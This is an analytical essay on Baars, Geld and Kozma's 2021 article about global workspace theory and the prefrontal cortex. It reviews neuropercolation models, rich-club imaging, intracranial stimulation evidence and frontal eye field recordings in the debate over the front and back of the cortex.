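# Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021) on global workspace theory and the prefrontal cortex

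## The article and its account of a workspace with no fixed place in the brain

Global workspace theory (GWT) is a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. According to GWT, a person becomes conscious of something, such as a face or a sudden pain, when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Baars calls this a broadcast. The processes that receive it are unconscious. The theory began from the puzzle of how a vast, parallel and mostly unconscious nervous system gives rise to a stream of consciousness that is serial and holds very little at a time.

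Neuroscientists disagree about where in the brain the broadcasting happens, and especially about the prefrontal cortex (PFC), the part of the frontal lobe in front of the areas that control movement. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021) addressed this dispute in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, a six-page opinion piece in *Frontiers in Psychology*, dated 10 November 2021, which contains no new experiment. They argue that GWT does not place consciousness in the PFC, that the PFC does take part in consciousness, and that it is misleading to frame the dispute as a contest between the front and the back of the cortex.

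Baars proposed global workspace theory (GWT). Natalie Geld, the founder of the company MedNeuro, had co-written the 2019 book *On Consciousness* with him, and the article's only figure comes from that book. Robert Kozma, of the mathematics department at the University of Memphis, had modelled abrupt changes in cortical activity for about two decades. Their first objective was to summarise GWT in the light of newer brain evidence. Their second was to answer two papers, Raccah, Block and Fox's review of brain stimulation studies and Shea and Frith's paper on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. Their third was to clarify some points about the conscious brain, chiefly that metacognition can itself be conscious or unconscious.

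Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like (how red looks, for instance), from access consciousness, which is the availability of a content for reasoning, report and the control of action. A broadcast explains access almost by definition, but whether it also explains how red looks is a further question. Baars and colleagues do not make this distinction. They use "conscious" for both perception and explicit thought, and they complain that their critics restrict the word to sensory events.

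The other distinction is between constitutive and enabling roles. A brain region has a constitutive role if its activity is part of what makes up the experience, and an enabling role if the experience merely depends on it, as all experience depends on blood flow. The claim that the PFC is "involved" in consciousness is compatible with either role, and so are the article's other verbs, "supports" and "participates". Much of the evidence that Baars and colleagues cite shows that the PFC is involved but doesn't show which role it has.

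### GWT, GNW and GWD

Part of the quarrel comes from using one name for three theories. The GWT of Baars's 1988 book, *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, is a psychological theory. Besides the broadcast, Baars proposed that conscious events carry new information to which the rest of the system adapts, are internally consistent, are shaped by unspoken assumptions belonging to the self, and follow one another in cycles of 100 to 200 milliseconds. None of these proposals specifies a brain region, and Baars and colleagues stress that the 1988 version made no claim about the role of the cortex.

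The global neuronal workspace (GNW) is a brain model that Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others have developed since 1998. In this model, neurons with long fibres carry the broadcast between distant areas. These neurons are densest in the PFC and in other association areas, which combine signals from many sources. If GNW is right, damage to the prefrontal part of this network should seriously impair the workspace.

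Global Workspace Dynamics (GWD) is Baars's later translation of GWT into brain terms. In *Global workspace dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) describe it for the cortico-thalamic system, which consists of the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. They argue that a conscious percept is unitary at any moment, but over time people can be conscious of an open-ended range of things, which a single anatomical hub could hardly serve. They therefore look for a functional hub, a capacity for combining and spreading signals that any region of the system can exercise for a moment. They call this "any-to-many" broadcasting.

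Baars and colleagues are therefore right that neither the 1988 book nor GWD makes the PFC essential to conscious vision. This is a weaker defence of GNW, which does emphasise the PFC and which they count as part of the same family. Their own position also wavers a little. After saying that GWT does not treat the PFC as essential for conscious vision, they later cite studies in humans and macaques as showing that the PFC "may be necessary for visual consciousness". The two statements don't contradict each other, because the first is about the theory and the second is about the data, but a reader could easily take either one as their overall position.

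### From local processing to broadcast

The 2013 paper uses the example of a billiard ball rolling nearby. Signals from the eyes reach many visual areas, each specialised for a feature such as colour, motion or object identity. This early processing is unconscious, and stimuli that a person never notices also send volleys of activity well into the cortex.

The next step is binding, in which the specialised areas exchange signals until they settle on one consistent interpretation, a single ball with a colour, a position and a path. Baars and colleagues describe this as a winner-take-all process, in which one coalition of areas prevails over its rivals. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye sees a different picture, and the viewer typically perceives one and then the other.

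The winning coalition then ignites. In the GNW literature, ignition is the sudden, self-amplifying spread of activity that brings a content into the workspace. The 2021 article uses the word more loosely, in one place for binding and broadcasting together and in another for the two-way broadcast alone. According to the 2013 account, a broadcast lasts about 100 to 200 milliseconds, and only one can occur in that time because broadcasts interfere with one another. Baars and colleagues suggest that this may be why consciousness holds so little at once.

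Each receiving area uses the signal in its own way. The article compares the signal to a fire alarm, which goes out to everyone because nobody can know in advance who will need to respond. Each listener interprets the alarm according to local conditions. Likewise, an area that plans hand movements and an area that stores words would use the same signal about a billiard ball differently. Almost all connections in the cortico-thalamic system run both ways, so signals also return to the source, a process called reentrant signalling, and the exchange narrows to the areas that matter for the task, just as the fire department finds where the alarm came from and then talks to the people there.

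The article's figure shows this scheme in three conscious events, each with a different source. The sight of a single star on a dark night starts from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, which has the resolution and contrast to register one point of light. The sight of a coffee cup within reach starts from the parietal cortex, which places objects in space. The feeling of knowing a word but being unable to recall it starts from the PFC. A broadcast follows in each case, and the PFC is a source for one kind of content among many.

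The figure illustrates a hypothesis, as its wording ("plausibly", "hypothesized") shows. The best-supported part of the scheme is the broad claim that conscious stimuli evoke more widespread, more intense and more correlated activity than matched unconscious stimuli do. The proposed starting points are much less secure. In the 2013 version of the figure, the broadcast of the coffee cup started in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), an object-recognition area on the underside of the brain, and there was a fourth source in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), beside the hippocampus. The text of the 2021 article puts the ignition of visual consciousness in IT and MTL, but its figure puts it in V1 and the parietal cortex. If broadcasts can start anywhere, each of these locations may be right for some content. But the article gives no rule for predicting the source of a given experience, which makes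 the figure hard to test.

Kozma's own work complicates this account. Kozma, Baars and Geld (2021), in *Evolutionary Advantages of Stimulus-Driven EEG Phase Transitions in the Upper Cortical Layers*, published a month after the opinion piece, link the broadcast to phase cones, waves of synchronised activity that spread from one point across the cortical sheet. But Kozma and Freeman (2017), in *Cinematic Operation of the Cerebral Cortex Interpreted via Critical Transitions*, had written that a cone's starting point varies at random from burst to burst and has no relation to the stimulus. In GWD, where a broadcast starts often determines the quality of the experience, so that sights come from visual cortex and sounds from auditory cortex. Both claims can hold if a cone starts at a random point within the right region. The recordings that Kozma and Freeman use as their main illustration came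 from an 8 × 8 grid of electrodes on a rabbit's visual cortex, so they could not show whether a cone had begun in another region.

### Neuropercolation

Baars and colleagues offer two formal ideas instead of a fixed location for the workspace. One is neuropercolation, a family of lattice models of the neuropil, the dense mesh of fibres and connections between neurons. They use it to show how a sheet of similar units can shift from scattered local activity to coherent activity across the whole sheet without any one unit controlling the rest.

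Kozma, Puljic and colleagues (2004), in *Phase Transitions in the Neuropercolation Model of Neural Populations*, give the simplest version of the model. The sites form a square grid whose opposite edges join, so every site has four neighbours. Each site is active (1) or inactive (0). At each step, all sites update at the same time. Each site takes the majority state among itself and its four neighbours with probability 1 − ε, and the opposite state with probability ε, where ε is the noise level.

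A grid of sixteen sites is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose it begins as a patchwork of two-by-two blocks, and that noise then turns one site in the top row the wrong way:

```
start       one error   next step   step after

1 1 0 0     1 1 1 0     1 1 1 1     1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0     1 1 0 0     1 1 1 0     1 1 1 1
0 0 1 1     0 0 1 1     0 0 1 1     0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1     0 0 1 1     0 0 1 1     0 0 1 1
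```

Without noise the starting pattern would last for ever, because at every site the count is 3 to 2 in favour of no change. The single error makes one inactive site active. That site now has three active states in its count, so it stays active, and it activates two of its neighbours, which then activate the last site of the block. The number of active sites rises from 8 to 9, 11 and then 12. One more error, in the remaining inactive block, sets off the same sequence (13, 15, 16) and the whole grid becomes active. An error in an active block would instead have pushed the grid towards inactivity. Once all sites agree, a single error no longer spreads, because the other four states in that site's count outnumber it and the next step corrects it.

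That holds only while errors are rare enough for the majority rule to correct them. At a noise level of 0.25, an average of four of the sixteen sites go wrong at each step, and agreement doesn't last. Sixteen sites are too few to show a sharp boundary, but Kozma and colleagues found one at a noise level of about 0.134 in simulations of much larger grids. Above that level, roughly half the sites are active at any time, in shifting patches, while below it the grid spends long periods either mostly active or mostly inactive.

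Long-distance connections raise the noise level at which the grid becomes disordered. This critical level rises to 0.170 when a quarter of the sites exchange one neighbour for a randomly chosen distant site, and to 0.223 when all four neighbours of every site are distant. A noise level of 0.15 therefore disorders the purely local grid but not the grid with a few long links. Kozma, Puljic and Freeman (2012), in *Thermodynamic Model of Criticality in the Cortex Based On EEG/ECOG Data*, report the same critical values for these two grids as probabilities of following the majority: 0.866 with local links only and 0.830 with 5 per cent of the links rewired. In the brain, long nerve fibres would correspond to the distant links.

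The evidence for the boundary comes from simulation. In *Random Majority Percolation*, Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2009) proved that at extremely low noise the grid spends nearly all its time in one of the two uniform states, but their methods could not prove the sharp transition near 0.134. Their results also show that the model changes state very slowly when noise is low. A 10 × 10 grid at a noise level of 0.01 would need about 10²² steps to go from all inactive to all active. Kozma and Freeman describe a cortex that forms and dissolves its patterns several times a second. To do this, it would have to stay close to the critical point, or some other process would have to move it back and forth across the boundary. Kozma and colleagues propose adjustments of noise and gain for that purpose.

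The model gives limited support to the idea of a workspace without a location. Every site in the basic grid is alike, so the absence of a privileged region is an assumption of the model, not a finding about the cortex. The model can also represent hubs, and in the 2004 simulations the critical noise was lower when a few sites held most of the long links than when the same number of links was spread more evenly. This is relevant to GNW, in which long-range neurons cluster in particular areas. The model also doesn't explain how a broadcast carries content. The grid's ordered state is either uniform activity or uniform silence, and a receiving area could not use either to distinguish a broadcast about a star from one about a coffee cup. Kozma and Freeman report cortical patterns that differ with the stimulus an animal has learned, but they attribute these to groups of neurons linked by learning,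 which the majority rule alone does not provide.

### The functional rich club

The other formal idea comes from brain imaging. In network science, a rich club is a set of highly connected nodes that connect more densely to one another than to the rest. In *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021) looked for such a club in the flow of information between brain regions. Baars and colleagues, who cite the 2019 preprint, call this club a "well-specified candidate" for a dynamic workspace that no single region contains.

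Deco and colleagues used functional MRI scans, which track changes in blood oxygen, from 1,003 healthy people at rest and during seven tasks, including gambling, language and working memory. They divided the brain into 80 regions. For each ordered pair of regions X and Y they asked how much the past of X helps to predict the next value of Y once the past of Y is known, and divided this by the total that both pasts together reveal about Y:

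F(X→Y) = I(Y next ; X past | Y past) / I(Y next ; X past, Y past)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A value of zero means X adds nothing. Summing these values gives each region a total inflow and a total outflow. A set of regions is scored by adding the flow within the set to the inflow of its members, then subtracting their outflow. The functional rich club for a task is the largest set that scores significantly higher than any other set of its size.

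The clubs differed somewhat from task to task. Deco and colleagues defined the global workspace as the regions common to all eight conditions. Eight regions qualified. Four lie towards the back of the brain's inner surface (the left precuneus, the left posterior cingulate and the isthmus of the cingulate on both sides), and Deco and colleagues class the other four as subcortical (the left nucleus accumbens, left putamen, right hippocampus and right amygdala). None is in the PFC. A frontal region, the rostral anterior cingulate, is included only when the threshold drops to six of the eight conditions. Deco and colleagues also deleted regions from a computer model of the resting brain. Deleting club members did more damage than deleting the same number of other regions when five were removed, but not when four were.

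It is surprising that an article defending the PFC cites the study by Deco and colleagues. The study supports the narrower claim that the workspace is spread over several regions, but it fits GWD poorly in other ways. The common core is by definition the part that stays the same across tasks, whereas the source in GWD changes with the content. The clubs for individual tasks, which do change, are a closer match. The scoring also favours regions that receive much and send little, although a broadcaster should send, and in these data the largest outflow came from sensory areas. Each prediction draws on ten scans, or about seven seconds, while a broadcast lasts a fifth of a second at most. Deco and colleagues say they did not study ignition for this reason. Their participants were also awake throughout, and the study did not compare stimuli that people noticed with stimuli that they missed.

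### The family of theories

Baars and colleagues treat all of this work as one "family" of theories in harmony with each other. They include GNW, Gerald Edelman's theory of reentrant signalling between groups of neurons, the neurodynamics of Kozma and Freeman, the rich club, and integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and colleagues developed. The theories do all tie consciousness to widespread, integrated activity rather than to an isolated spot.

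The inclusion of IIT is the doubtful part. IIT defines consciousness as integrated information, a measure of how far the parts of a physical system constrain one another as a whole. This definition leaves out what the system does with a content, including whether it broadcasts it, while GWT defines consciousness by that use. Koch, Tononi and their colleagues also locate the neural basis of conscious contents in a "posterior hot zone" of sensory and association areas at the back of the cortex, while GNW gives the PFC a leading role. The predictions of GNW and IIT differ enough that researchers have run an experiment to test them against each other.

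In 2013 Baars and colleagues had distinguished their theory from Tononi's more sharply. They observed that his measure seemed "less directional" than their theory, in which a signal goes from a source to its receivers, and they named this direction of flow as a testable difference from other proposals. They added that the theories of the day were strikingly similar and that it was unclear whether major differences would emerge. The word "family" is harmless as a label for that resemblance, but it is a problem when the subject is the PFC, because a result that favours either GNW or IIT over the other cannot count for or against a family that contains both.

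## Electrical stimulation and the dispute over the front and back of the cortex

### The 2017 exchange

In October 2017 the *Journal of Neuroscience* published two opposed papers on where consciousness depends on the cortex. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back?*, argued for the back. Koch and Tononi were among the co-authors. Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau argued for the front in a companion paper, *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?*

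Boly and colleagues looked for the smallest set of brain mechanisms that is jointly sufficient for a conscious percept. They set aside anything that only makes the percept possible or follows from it, such as arousal, attention and the preparation of a report. Their most striking evidence came from surgical patients. One, known as A, lost most of both frontal lobes in the 1930s. He later toured a neurological institute in a party that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. Another patient's IQ rose after surgeons removed nearly all of the PFC on both sides. But damage further back can remove one kind of conscious content and leave the rest. People with damage to the right fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, can lose the ability to recognise faces, and damage to nearby visual cortex can abolish the perception of colour.

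The lesion evidence for the front and back of the cortex is less comparable than it looks. Patient A's surgeons spared Broca's area, part of which is usually counted as PFC. No comparable patient exists for the back of the cortex, because extensive damage to both sides of it is extremely rare. Boly and colleagues relied instead on injuries to the rear of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Doctors found such injuries in 98 per cent of head-injury patients who were still in a vegetative state after a year. Because these injuries are to connections, they are only indirect evidence about the posterior cortex.

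The imaging argument concerned whether frontal activity reflects seeing a stimulus or reporting it. When people press a button to show what they see, frontal areas respond more to seen than to unseen stimuli. In a binocular rivalry experiment without the button press, differences remained only in occipital and parietal regions. Boly and colleagues also cited studies of sleep, when people have experiences without performing a task. Activity in the "posterior hot zone" distinguished dreaming from dreamless sleep, and researchers could use posterior but not anterior activity to predict whether a dream contained faces, places or speech.

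Odegaard and colleagues concluded that the prefrontal cortex has an "essential role in enabling the subjective experience" of perception, as quoted in a later study of rats, *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia is selectively associated with activity in posteromedial cortex*. As their own title indicates, they object that a patient who seems normal, or a scan that shows no frontal difference, is a null finding, which may reflect a weak test. The positive evidence for a prefrontal role includes imaging studies of seen and unseen stimuli, and studies in which patients with prefrontal damage do worse on controlled visual tasks. Both sides used one of those patient studies, which found that frontal damage raised the threshold for seeing images shown for 16 milliseconds and then masked. Boly and colleagues replied that the patients still saw the images, so the damaged areas may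 adjust perception without generating it.

Baars and colleagues cite a paper Koch co-wrote as part of their family of theories, and they don't argue against him by name or cite the 2017 exchange. But his view of the PFC was close to the one they wanted to refute. In June 2021, five months before their article appeared, he wrote in the Scientific American article *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience* that the prefrontal regions important for thinking "have little to do with consciousness". He had also commented on a draft of the review they were attacking.

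### Stimulating an awake brain

The review, *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (2021), was by Omri Raccah, a psychologist; Ned Block, the philosopher who separated phenomenal from access consciousness; and Kieran Fox, then at Stanford's medical school. They tried to get past the stalemate with evidence from intracranial electrical stimulation (iES). Imaging shows which areas are active during an experience, while iES lets doctors change an area's activity and ask whether the experience changes too.

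The patients usually have epilepsy that drugs don't control. Surgeons place tens to hundreds of electrodes on or in the brain to find where the seizures begin, and doctors use the same electrodes to map the tissue that surgery must spare. They pass a current between two neighbouring electrodes, typically at 50 pulses a second and 2 to 10 milliamperes, and ask an open question such as "Did you notice anything?" In sham trials they do the same without a current, to identify patients who report something because they feel they ought to.

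Raccah and colleagues asked what electrical stimulation should do if prefrontal activity is part of what makes a perception conscious. Suppose a patient is looking at the doctor's face. Passing current through the face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus often distorts how the face looks to the patient. One patient reported, "Your nose got saggy; went to the left." According to GNW, a coalition of neurons that includes the lateral PFC, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, maintains the face in the workspace and broadcasts it. Passing current through the lateral PFC should therefore disturb the broadcast or change its content, and the patient should notice some change in the face or the rest of the scene. Seeing something that isn't there would not fit the prediction, because the broadcast is supposed to carry what the senses have already supplied.

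Raccah and colleagues introduce the example of the doctor's face when discussing a version of higher-order theory, which holds that a perception becomes conscious when the PFC represents it a second time. They derive much the same prediction for workspace theories. They acknowledge that most theorists had said nothing specific about iES, so GNW's proponents had not endorsed this prediction.

### What patients reported

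Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020) provided the largest body of data in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*. They stimulated 1,537 sites in 67 patients and counted a site as responsive if the patient noticed any change, including a muscle twitch. The elicitation rate is the share of sites that were responsive. They sorted the sites into seven networks, each a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together when a person is at rest.

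| Network | Sites | Responsive sites | Elicitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | 291 | 159 | 55% |
| Visual | 182 | 94 | 52% |
| Salience | 210 | 104 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | 71 | 28 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | 169 | 54 | 32% |
| Limbic | 195 | 47 | 24% |
| Default | 419 | 87 | 21% |
| All | 1,537 | 573 | 37% |

Using a finer division into 17 networks, Raccah and colleagues found the highest response rate, about 67 per cent (35 of 52 sites), in the network that includes regions such as primary visual cortex. The lowest rates in the whole brain were in the most anterior PFC, and stimulating the frontal pole, at the very front, produced no effects. Weak current doesn't explain the lack of responses, because in every network the unresponsive sites had received more current, on average, than the responsive sites needed. False reports don't explain the pattern either, since patients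 reported something in only 11 of 116 sham trials, and one patient accounted for five of those.

An earlier study, *Changes in subjective experience elicited by direct stimulation of the human orbitofrontal cortex* (Fox, 2018), covered the part of the PFC above the eyes. It included 172 sites in 22 patients, and stimulation had no reported effect at 83 per cent of the sites. At the others, patients reported smells, tastes, bodily sensations and sometimes an emotion such as sadness, but never a visual change. The responsive sites lay in the middle and rear of the region.

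A few cases are more dramatic. In 2013 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, in two patients. Both felt that a challenge was coming and that they had to get through it, and one compared the feeling to driving into a storm. In 2000 Olaf Blanke and colleagues stimulated the left lateral PFC in two patients. One reported a church, a castle and a big room all at once, and the other described a young man in the next room, including his clothes. Raccah and colleagues doubt that these were visual experiences, because the second patient likened hers to "an idea or thought" and later patients stimulated at similar sites reported only non-visual thoughts. Malach, in *The role of Prefrontal cortex in conscious perception*, suggests that the current may have spread into fibre pathways, in which case the images need not have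 arisen in the PFC.

In the case closest to the prediction, also from 2000, Jean-Pierre Vignal and colleagues stimulated the right lateral PFC of a patient who was looking at the doctor. The doctor's face seemed to change into others, once without glasses and once with a hat. A disturbed broadcast might have this effect. But the patient had seen similar faces a little earlier while looking at the doctor's lab coat, so the stimulation may have produced hallucinated faces that just appeared where the real one was. Raccah and colleagues know of no other case in which stimulating the lateral PFC may have altered the perception of a real face.

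They conclude that the stimulation studies suggest "no general role for the PFC" in conscious experience, though the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortices may underlie some emotional experience.

### How much silence proves

A silent site is a null finding, so Odegaard and colleagues' complaint about null findings applies to it. Raccah and colleagues themselves list several reasons for caution. Nobody knows exactly whether the current excites neurons, inhibits them or does both, or how far it spreads. The patients have brain disease, usually epilepsy, and years of illness may have reorganised their brains. A patient whose mind is wandering might miss a change in perception, and some effects may be too subtle for anyone to report. Fox and colleagues gave their patients no task, so they could not have detected a small loss of accuracy or speed.

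The most serious difficulty is that stimulation may work worst in the kind of tissue that GNW is about. In visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to similar features, so a local current affects many of them in the same way and the patient sees a flash. Prefrontal neurons respond to mixtures of features, and the PFC spreads its information over larger circuits. Fox and colleagues estimate that a pulse directly influences about 500,000 cells, which may be too few to change what such a circuit represents. They add that hubs, including frontoparietal regions, may quickly dissipate the current through their many long-distance connections, which a workspace needs according to GNW. Raccah and colleagues answer that the current should still cause some disturbance in dense circuits, as it does in the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortices. Their answer is reasonable, but it doesn't establish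 how often a patient would notice the disturbance.

Stimulating the posterior cingulate cortex also rarely has an effect, although it lies towards the back of the brain and is one of the eight regions that Deco and colleagues identified as the common core of the workspace. If a lack of effect ruled a region out, it would count against their core as much as against the lateral PFC. The rates in the table correlate more closely with a network's distance from sensation and movement than with how far forward it lies. Koch reads them as evidence for the back of the cortex, but the highest rate belongs to the somatomotor network, where a felt twitch counts as an effect, and nobody in this dispute thinks that motor cortex is therefore the seat of consciousness.

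### The article's four replies

Baars and colleagues attribute a stronger claim to the review by Raccah and colleagues than it contains. They summarize it as holding that the PFC is "not causally involved in enabling consciousness". But Raccah and colleagues said they were concerned with what constitutes consciousness, not what enables it. They also allowed that the PFC might control arousal, and so enable experience, without being part of it.

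Raccah and colleagues cite Baars's book among the workspace theories and say that "all higher-order and global workspace views" give the PFC a constitutive role. Baars, Geld and Kozma reply that GWT never made the PFC essential to conscious vision. Raccah and colleagues' claim is wrong about both the 1988 theory and GWD, so the correction defends Baars's own theories against the stimulation evidence. It does not defend GNW, which was the source of the face prediction.

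Baars and colleagues also say that the review's own evidence contradicts it, since prefrontal stimulation produced smells, feelings and thoughts. These cases refute the claim that the PFC has no causal involvement in consciousness, but not the claim that it has no general role, because Raccah and colleagues reported them and accounted for them in their conclusion. A region can produce feelings of determination without having any part in seeing a cup. Malach's "localist" theory, in which each cortical area supports its own kind of content and the PFC supports things like thinking and introspection, would also predict these cases. GNW needs evidence that prefrontal stimulation disturbs whatever the patient is already perceiving, and only Vignal's patient comes close to providing it.

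The complaint that the review restricts consciousness to sensory events is mostly mistaken. Raccah and colleagues define consciousness as what an experience is like, and they discuss emotions, urges, memories and thoughts at length. But the complaint has some basis, because they treat changes in thought as neutral between the two camps, on the ground that opponents of prefrontal theories can also accept that conscious thought depends on the PFC. If so, those opponents already accept that the PFC may be part of what makes up some conscious experiences. Boly and colleagues also allowed for this when they suggested that some frontal regions might contribute feelings of reflection, value and emotion. The remaining disagreement is about whether perception needs the PFC, which is a narrower question than the phrase "the role of the PFC in consciousness" suggests.

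The objection that front and back are an artificial division fits the 2017 debate better than it fits the review by Raccah and colleagues, who divide the PFC into subregions and find that these differ. They add that the cingulate results support neither the workspace theories nor the posterior hot zone. Baars and colleagues argue that the cortex's dense two-way connections make a separate prefrontal role implausible. But dense connections are compatible with a division of labour. The fusiform gyrus is well connected to the rest of the cortex, yet stimulating it changes the perception of faces in particular. The elicitation rates would have supported the objection better, because they differ mainly between sensory or motor networks and association networks, and association networks extend over both the front and the back.

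### What is left of the challenge

The challenge still has some force against GNW. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theory* (2023) states that, for GNW, activity in a frontoparietal network accompanies every conscious experience. If prefrontal activity also helps to maintain the experience, disrupting enough of it should change the experience. Yet when electrical stimulation disrupts small, local areas of the lateral PFC, resting patients seldom mention a change. A defender of GNW can plausibly reply that the rest of the network compensates or that the current was too local, but must then explain how much disruption would be enough. The evidence therefore lowers the probability of a version of GNW in which each patch of lateral PFC is indispensable, but has much less bearing on a version with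 spare capacity.

Later studies have begun to replace the open question with finer measures. Belkhir and colleagues (2026) stimulated patients' brains during tasks and found that errors, and speed on correct trials, varied with when the current started and stopped. They propose using that timing instead of classifying trials as positive or negative. Their study did not address consciousness, but the same method could reveal prefrontal effects that a patient at rest would never mention. Some of the positive findings also need checking. In *Mapping the Effects of Intracranial Electrical Stimulation of the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex*, a newer study, Pantis, Lyu and colleagues describe earlier results in that region as mixed and several as unreplicated.

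Animal experiments permit stronger interventions. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in non-human primates and mice (2026) includes a test of whether consciousness requires the PFC. The researchers plan to manipulate the PFC and measure how well they can still read conscious content from the posterior parietal cortex. They will collect data until the evidence favours one answer by at least ten to one, so a null result could also count as evidence.

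Such experiments bear less on Baars's theories, because Baars and colleagues say that GWT and GWD neither assert nor deny the dominance of any region. An unresponsive PFC is therefore no problem for these theories, but a responsive PFC is not much support either, and Baars and colleagues can't consistently call the review's positive cases "a wealth of evidence" for their theory. This is a real weakness, though perhaps not a fatal one. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024) classes the location predictions of both GNW and IIT as fairly peripheral to those theories, and the 2023 protocol describes the posterior hot zone as only an auxiliary prediction of IIT. A theory can survive without a fixed location if it makes risky predictions about something else.

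The obvious way to test GWD is to measure the broadcast itself. Boly and colleagues recommended stimulating one site while recording from distant ones. If a prefrontal current makes a patient smell something or feel a sudden resolve, GWD predicts that activity will spread widely from the source and that signals will return to it. Stimulation that the patient doesn't notice should produce a weaker or narrower spread, even at the same site and the same current. If activity spread equally far whether or not the patient noticed the stimulation, that would count against GWD, wherever in the cortex the electrodes were.

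## What recordings of prefrontal activity show

Apart from the stimulation cases, most of the positive evidence in the 2021 article comes from recordings, especially from the frontal eye field (FEF), a region at the rear of the PFC that helps control eye movements. Baars and colleagues rely on two studies of this region, one in monkeys and one in people.

### The frontal eye field

Libedinsky and Livingstone (2011) studied monkeys during motion-induced blindness, an illusion in which a conspicuous target on a moving background seems to vanish for a few seconds. According to Michel's *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, a review that defends a prefrontal view, FEF activity closely followed the monkeys' reports of a disappearance, whether the target had really gone or only seemed to. The fast responses, at about 60 milliseconds or less, also correlated with the reports. Libedinsky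 and Livingstone argued that this correlation was unlikely to come from early visual areas, because the visual areas whose activity follows perception respond later. They concluded that frontal areas help to generate the contents of visual perception.

The human study is Kirchner and colleagues' *Ultra-rapid sensory responses in the human frontal eye field region* (2009). They recorded from inside the FEF region of 11 patients with drug-resistant epilepsy during visual and auditory tests that required no eye movements. On average, the response began 24 milliseconds after a sound and 45 milliseconds after a visual stimulus. Baars and colleagues call these results similar to the monkey results, but they are similar only in speed. Kirchner and colleagues report how soon the FEF responds and how soon its response varies with the features of the stimulus, but they do not report a difference between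 seen and unseen stimuli.

From these latencies Baars and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Cells in the FEF begin to fire about 50 to 60 milliseconds after a stimulus appears.
2. Visual consciousness of the stimulus emerges only after about 300 milliseconds.
3. The FEF is part of the PFC.
4. So the PFC is active very early, and visual consciousness must involve several regions of the cortex.

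But according to the first two steps, the FEF responds about 240 milliseconds before the experience. Baars and colleagues themselves say that the FEF takes part in "pre-conscious" processing. The retina responds even earlier, and nobody concludes that retinal activity is part of an experience. At best, then, the latencies suggest that the FEF response helps enable the experience. If visual consciousness began at 60 milliseconds, the FEF response could be part of it, but then the second step would be false.

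The correlation with the monkeys' reports is better evidence than the latency, though it doesn't show that the signal originates in the PFC. *Marmosets*, a review of frontal and parietal networks, notes that FEF latencies are comparable to those of V2, an early visual area. It suggests that the FEF may connect directly with visual cortex, or may receive signals from the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, through the thalamus. The thalamus also carries information about visibility. *Neural activity in the visual thalamus reflects perceptual suppression* (2009) reports recordings from two macaques during an illusion that made a bright patch disappear. Cells in the pulvinar, a large part of the thalamus, changed their firing with the patch's visibility, even when the monkeys were only watching. This doesn't establish that the pulvinar signal is early enough to explain the FEF's.

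The figure of 300 milliseconds comes from experiments in which researchers show a faint or masked stimulus many times and look for the moment when brain activity on seen and unseen trials begins to differ. Michel cites masking studies that put this moment at about 270 to 300 milliseconds, and an intracranial study that found no activity specific to reported words before 150 milliseconds. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, reviewed 37 articles on recordings from inside the human skull and put it at about 250 milliseconds for vision, with variation between tasks. Hearing may be different, since they describe a study of 31 patients in which noticed sounds evoked activity after only 25 milliseconds in the rear part of the right middle frontal gyrus, close to the FEF. The experience itself might also begin somewhat earlier or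 later than the moment when brain activity begins to differ. The figure is therefore uncertain by 100 milliseconds or more, but for vision the FEF response is earlier than any of these estimates.

The FEF is also an unusual example of the lateral PFC, the main region in dispute in the debate about GNW. Baars and colleagues quote Kirchner and colleagues' conclusion that the FEF "belongs to a network of low-level neocortical sensory areas". Someone who locates visual consciousness at the back of the cortex could accept that conclusion and say that one strip of the PFC behaves like sensory cortex. Fast responses also occur outside the FEF. In *Flow of activation from V1 to frontal cortex in humans*, Foxe and Simpson found activity over the occipital cortex at 56 milliseconds and in the dorsolateral frontal cortex by 80 milliseconds. But a fast response alone doesn't tie the lateral PFC to awareness.

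Interventions on the FEF have had mixed results. In *Saccade Generation by the Frontal Eye Fields in Rhesus Monkeys Is Separable*, Lee, Ahn and Keller (2012) temporarily inactivated the FEF. The monkeys had trouble moving their eyes to remembered locations on the opposite side, but they still detected visual stimuli there. *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex* reports that monkeys with permanent FEF lesions neglect the opposite side of space but soon recover. By contrast, Michel cites an experiment in which a magnetic pulse over the human FEF helped people detect a stimulus they would otherwise have missed. The pulse came 40 milliseconds before the stimulus, so it probably prepared the visual system, perhaps by directing attention, which is again an enabling role.

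### The eye's small movements

The eyes constantly make small movements, and if these stop, the image fades from view. Baars and colleagues write that the FEF is involved in this tremor, and count this as support for a prefrontal role in consciousness. But the eye muscles are involved too, and they are not part of the experience. They keep the image moving across the retina so that the visual system has something to respond to. The evidence that the FEF is involved is also thin, because the study Baars and colleagues cite at this point, by Kirchner and colleagues, measured sensory responses in tests that did not require eye movements.

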